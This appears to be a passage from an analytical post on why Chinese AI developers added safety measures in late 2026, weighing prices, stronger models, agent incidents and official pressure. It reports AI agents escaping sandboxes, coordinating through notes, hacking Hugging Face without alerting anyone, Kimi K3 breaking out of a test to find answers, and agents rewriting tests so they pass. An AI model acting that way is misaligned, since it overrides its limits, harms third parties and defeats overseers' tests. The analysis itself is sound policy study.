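Officials have repeatedly made rules easier for companies to follow. The draft standard on annotation (the human labelling of training examples) required 30 percent of the labelled examples to concern safety, and the final version requires 3 percent. The draft of the companion rules required providers to have a person take over a conversation in high-risk situations such as suicidal thoughts. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The government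 has also become less committed to a general AI law. It promised a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work for AI's "healthy development". In April 2026, state media published two articles arguing against such a law.

International competition strengthens these incentives. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). President Trump also opposed a slowdown. A regulator in either country may hesitate to delay its own companies for the same reason that a company hesitates to delay a model.

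But Beijing has been willing to burden companies to prevent harms it takes seriously. It kept the registration system throughout the price war, and it made the companion rules stricter for children while relaxing them for adults. Alibaba and ByteDance would have kept their personalized assistants if Beijing always put growth first. Officials may be more willing to act against political dissent and harm to children because they see both regularly, whereas they have not yet had to respond to an AI-assisted pandemic. They also already had tests for banned content, while Wang's comments suggest that they still lack the means to check other guardrails routinely.

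The objection therefore accounts for weak regulation better than it supports the thin-margins explanation. A government that avoids frontier rules because it fears falling behind the United States wouldn't necessarily add them if Chinese companies raised their prices. It might add them if the United States accepted similar limits. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of very advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

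## What companies did and said as conditions changed

Between September and November 2026, after average token prices had doubled, six Chinese developers took new steps against severe harms from their models. ByteDance set up a safety department, Moonshot removed hacking material from a model's training, and Tencent published independent tests of frontier risks. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba also took new precautions.

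This sequence seems to support the thin-margins explanation, which predicts more safety spending some time after prices rise. But in the same months Chinese models became much better at hacking, AI agents broke out of test environments, and officials spoke more openly about loss of control. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also had plenty of money before prices rose.

### ByteDance's new department

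On 13 October the Shanghai outlet The Paper reported an internal email about a new department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness at Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend, and preparedness means getting ready for the dangers of more capable models. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the department will specify how models should behave, test their safety, train them, build protections and monitor risks. It will work on agents that exceed their authority and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which China's content rules don't require anyone to test.

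TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that Yan Lin will lead the department and answer to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. This should give the safety staff some influence over how Seed trains its models. But Wu is also in charge of building those models, and may have to decide whether to delay a release because of a bad test result. The department's reported remit doesn't include the power to stop a release.

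A day after the news, Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. At the earlier figure of 2 million yuan for a Chinese specialist, they would cost 20 million yuan a year, and probably more with Californian salaries. ByteDance could have paid that at any point in the price war. The job advertisement also promised the team computing power comparable to what Seed's frontier-model teams get, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). If Seed keeps this promise, the computing power would be worth far more than the salaries, especially while chips are scarce.

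The department takes over ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat. The Paper called the department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier developer, although Zhipu had already reported having a small safety center.

A department's name doesn't reliably show what it does. In August ByteDance reportedly formed another department for "AI data and safety", led by former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. Judging by the description in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it mainly finds, generates and cleans training data.

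Seed gave a commercial reason for the hiring, saying that safety will determine whether companies can deploy models widely. This makes sense for agents, since few businesses would give an agent access to their accounts if it might ignore instructions. It makes less sense for safety work on weapons, which customers don't pay for. If Seed really does that work, it probably has a motive besides sales.

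### Moonshot's missing hacking data

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the day CAICT reported the recovery in prices, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the environments used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It kept the material that teaches general coding.

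Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

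Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. K3.1 Pro still solves more than twice as many of the tasks as K3.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to slightly below it, and Moonshot says the best closed models are better still. So it met its goal, but the goal allows Moonshot to publish an almost equally capable model whenever a rival releases a more capable open one. Even if every developer followed this rule, open models could become very dangerous while each new one stayed just behind the current leader. A single developer that ignored the rule would raise the limit for all the others.

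The removal doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot also cut the share of false claims in its own accuracy test from 23.4 to 8.3 percent, which customers would notice.

Removing training data suits open-weight models because it still has some effect after people download the model, whereas a separate filter can be left out by anyone else who hosts it. Someone with enough skill and computing power could train the missing knowledge back in, but most casual attackers would not manage that.

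### Moonshot's choices in July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Forkast (2026) and others pointed out that the weights were due for release four days later. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that Moonshot went ahead with the release.

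Those dates are some of the best public evidence of how long testing takes. Unless the government testers had access before the launch, they needed only a week to find the weakness. Moonshot could have run a similar test before it announced a date. Once it had announced one, a delay would have disappointed developers waiting for the model.

Haste is one possible reason, but Moonshot may also have judged that K3 was too weak at hacking to matter. K3 scored 32.2 percent on a benchmark of 41 software flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot could no longer argue that its model was too weak by October, because a K3.1 Pro trained on everything would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's own test.

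Low prices do not explain the difference between July and October well. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that K3 cost nearly as much as Anthropic's mid-tier models and far more than earlier Kimi models. Moonshot was already charging high prices when it released K3 with weak cyber safeguards. But K3 was expensive to run, so Moonshot may not have earned a high margin, and any extra income would have taken time to pay for safety work.

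### Zhipu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba

AI Safety in China had reported by 10 September that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) adds that the company carried out security reviews before releasing the weights. A staged release lets a developer look for misuse while it can still withhold the weights. American testers had found the weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2, after anyone could already download it.

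A staged release can also be good business, because nobody else can host the model and undercut the developer's price while the developer holds back the weights. Alibaba, which added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed, benefits in the same way. Both companies would have had some reason to withhold weights even if they didn't care about safety.

DeepSeek has published work on how it reduces reward hacking, or cheating by agents. For example, an agent told to fix a program so that it passes a test might rewrite the test instead. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent this, because customers don't want an agent that only appears to have fixed their software. But the same tendency can lead an agent to bypass security measures, so the work may reduce more serious risks as well.

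The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia is harder to explain by sales, since it covers weapons and loss of control, and some of the results are unflattering. But DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September without waiting for the results of Concordia's assessment of V4-Pro, which came out about two months later. Moonshot's test suggests that V4.1-Flash is very good at hacking.

Tencent disclosed the most. It published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. A system card describes a model's abilities, tests and limits, and this one includes independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke writes that no major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations in a system card before.

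The SemiAnalysis count of published safety results ends on 15 September, so it would not include any of these measures taken after that date. Its low figure of 3.6 percent therefore describes the period before most of them. Another count is needed to find out whether Tencent's card was an exception, since a few prominent documents would barely change the average across hundreds of releases.

### The possible causes and their dates

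The measures followed several changes that happened close together.

| Time in 2026 | What changed | New safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Zhipu and other companies raise prices | |
| June | GLM-5.2 impresses American developers; officials start private talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models | |
| July | Kimi K3 launches at a high price; OpenAI's agents are found to have hacked Hugging Face; the White House accuses Moonshot of using banned chips | |
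| August | DeepSeek starts charging more at peak hours; K3 escapes a test environment | DeepSeek's safer version of V4-Pro |
| September | Chinese regulators warn about loss of control and biological risks | Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 |
| October | The government proposes export controls on hacking tools | ByteDance's department, DeepSeek's work on reward hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| By 1 December | Officials announce plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI | Tencent's system card, Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek and Alibaba's guardrails |

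Prices rose before all of these measures, but higher prices explain the individual companies' actions poorly. DeepSeek already had a high API margin, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had other income. This explanation fits Zhipu best, because its margin was recovering and it released GLM-5.3 soon after. But the money from its July share sale could have paid for far more safety work than its gross profit could.

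Stronger models best explain why Moonshot removed some of its new model's training data. The company measured how much better the model would be at hacking and cited that ability as the reason for its decision. Other Chinese models were improving too. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.8 in work as an agent. A company whose models can do more harm has more reason to restrict them, whether it worries about the victims, its reputation or the government's reaction.

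Two incidents had also made the danger from agents less hypothetical. In the larger one, OpenAI researchers had about 1,200 agents work on a benchmark of software flaws that included some impossible tasks. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes how agents escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments), left notes for one another, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. None of them alerted a person. On 26 August, OpenAI and two groups of safety researchers published reports on the incident, with Chinese translations.

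The other incident involved a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The US security company Frontier Security said K3 had broken out of a British government test environment, The Straits Times reported on 7 August in *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). K3 went online to look for the benchmark's answers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches.

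These incidents could easily have influenced ByteDance, which announced its department seven weeks after the Hugging Face reports and made it responsible for keeping agents within authorized limits. They are a less likely reason for the department's work on biological and nuclear risks. A large company also needs time to agree on a new department, so ByteDance may have started planning before the reports came out.

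Official attention could explain almost any of the measures. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies in private talks that began in June. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may set different rules for models with different levels of risk. A developer that wants to keep releasing open weights has good reason to act carefully before officials decide.

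The draft export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws, appeared only a week before K3.1 Pro. They probably didn't cause Moonshot's measure, because Moonshot must have removed the data before or during training, which takes much longer than a week for a model of that size. But Moonshot could have heard about the plans in advance or expected them. Lawfare argued after K3's release that Chinese regulators would eventually restrict very capable models, because some of the hacking done with them would embarrass the Communist Party.

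Foreign pressure was strong by July, but much of it concerned other matters. The White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and Anthropic had accused Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. Removing hacking data would not resolve either complaint. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that American officials were also discussing how to make open models less appealing, and removing the data might help with that threat. Moonshot would have had a harder time keeping foreign customers if criminals had used its model in a major attack.

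Dates alone can't separate most of these causes. K3's launch, a speech on AI by Xi Jinping and the news about Hugging Face all came within about eight days in July, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) discusses them together. A safety project that began in August could have been a response to any of them, or to higher revenue. The companies may also have copied one another, in which case only the first few needed another reason to act.

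The dates count against a simple version of the thin-margins explanation, in which each company starts spending on safety once its own margin allows it. Companies with very different finances took new measures within about three months of one another, which is more likely if they were reacting to a shared cause, such as stronger models, the agent incidents or pressure from officials. Higher prices may still have made it easier for Zhipu and Moonshot to take these measures.

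China Media Project lists Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and a ByteDance subsidiary among the companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge along with DeepSeek. ByteDance announced its new department 22 months later, so agreeing to the pledge wasn't enough by itself to bring that about.

### A founder, an engineer and the scientists

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in late 2026 that countries will have to cooperate to keep AI safe once it can improve itself. This remark and the chief executive's signature on the call to ban superintelligence suggest that Zhipu's leaders worry about severe harm. But by June the company hadn't published the safety framework it promised in 2024. Calling for international cooperation is also easy for a company, because it leaves the hard decisions to governments.

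Other founders are harder to judge. Liang Wenfeng's silence says little about his beliefs, particularly if officials have told DeepSeek to avoid the press.

Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, has been much more open. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips. On 13 September, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, he published a personal essay that *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates in part. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within a year. He still works on the models, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He reasons that if he slowed down or sabotaged the training, other companies would still build the same models and end his career.

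Liu's reasoning has nothing to do with margins. He works for the company with the highest known API margin in China, and he would presumably feel the same pressure if DeepSeek doubled its prices. His essay is good evidence that at least one engineer sees the competition as a race that no one can leave unilaterally. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because he doesn't work on safety and writes only about his own job and model training.

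Liu also sees low prices as a safeguard. He fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak models, so he wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that minds losing this much takes the greatest risks.

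This belief could weaken frontier safeguards even at a company with money and skill. If the main danger is that American companies will monopolize AI, releasing a powerful model for free reduces that danger, and delaying the release for long testing increases it. Liang reportedly expressed a milder version of this view to investors, saying he kept prices low to make the model affordable. The price war and the missing safeguards might therefore both stem partly from what the company's people believe, instead of one causing the other.

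Liu doesn't speak for DeepSeek, which neither endorsed the essay nor asked him to take it down. Zhang found that reactions to it on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and that some people dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmist. People who think American safety warnings are a pretext for holding China back may be less willing to adopt American safety methods. But people who choose to post on forums may not represent the staff who decide when to release a model.

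Chinese scientists have been more critical of the models. Thorbecke describes tests of five leading open-weight models by a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University. The researchers found that the basic elements of a loss of human control were already appearing and could be measured. Their work makes it harder for developers to say that the risk is imaginary or impossible to test. But it can't explain why a company failed to run such tests, because the researchers studied finished models, not the decisions behind them.

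### Testing time and first-hand accounts

None of these statements is a first-hand account of a Chinese developer cutting safety work or shortening a test because of prices or a deadline. Liu describes pressure to keep building, and Seed and Moonshot describe safety work they added. An employee who had watched a manager cancel a test would have reasons to keep quiet, such as a confidentiality agreement or fear of losing the job, so the lack of such an account doesn't show that no company cut safety work or testing. But the evidence that the price war caused companies to cut testing is still indirect.

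Moonshot allowed 11 days between the launch of K3 and the planned release of its weights, and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Outsiders therefore had only one more day to test K3.1 Pro before its weights were due to become public, despite the new concern about hacking. Moonshot may have tested the models for longer in private before each launch. It launched K3.1 Pro only 14 weeks after K3, so the data removal can't have slowed development much.

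Most of the other measures didn't require a long delay either. ByteDance can hire researchers while it keeps releasing models, and Concordia assessed DeepSeek's model after customers were already using it. Tencent could prepare much of its system card during development. Zhipu's staged release is the main exception, although it delayed the free weights and may not have delayed the paid service. Companies in a hurry are likely to choose precautions that require some money and staff but let them keep their release dates.
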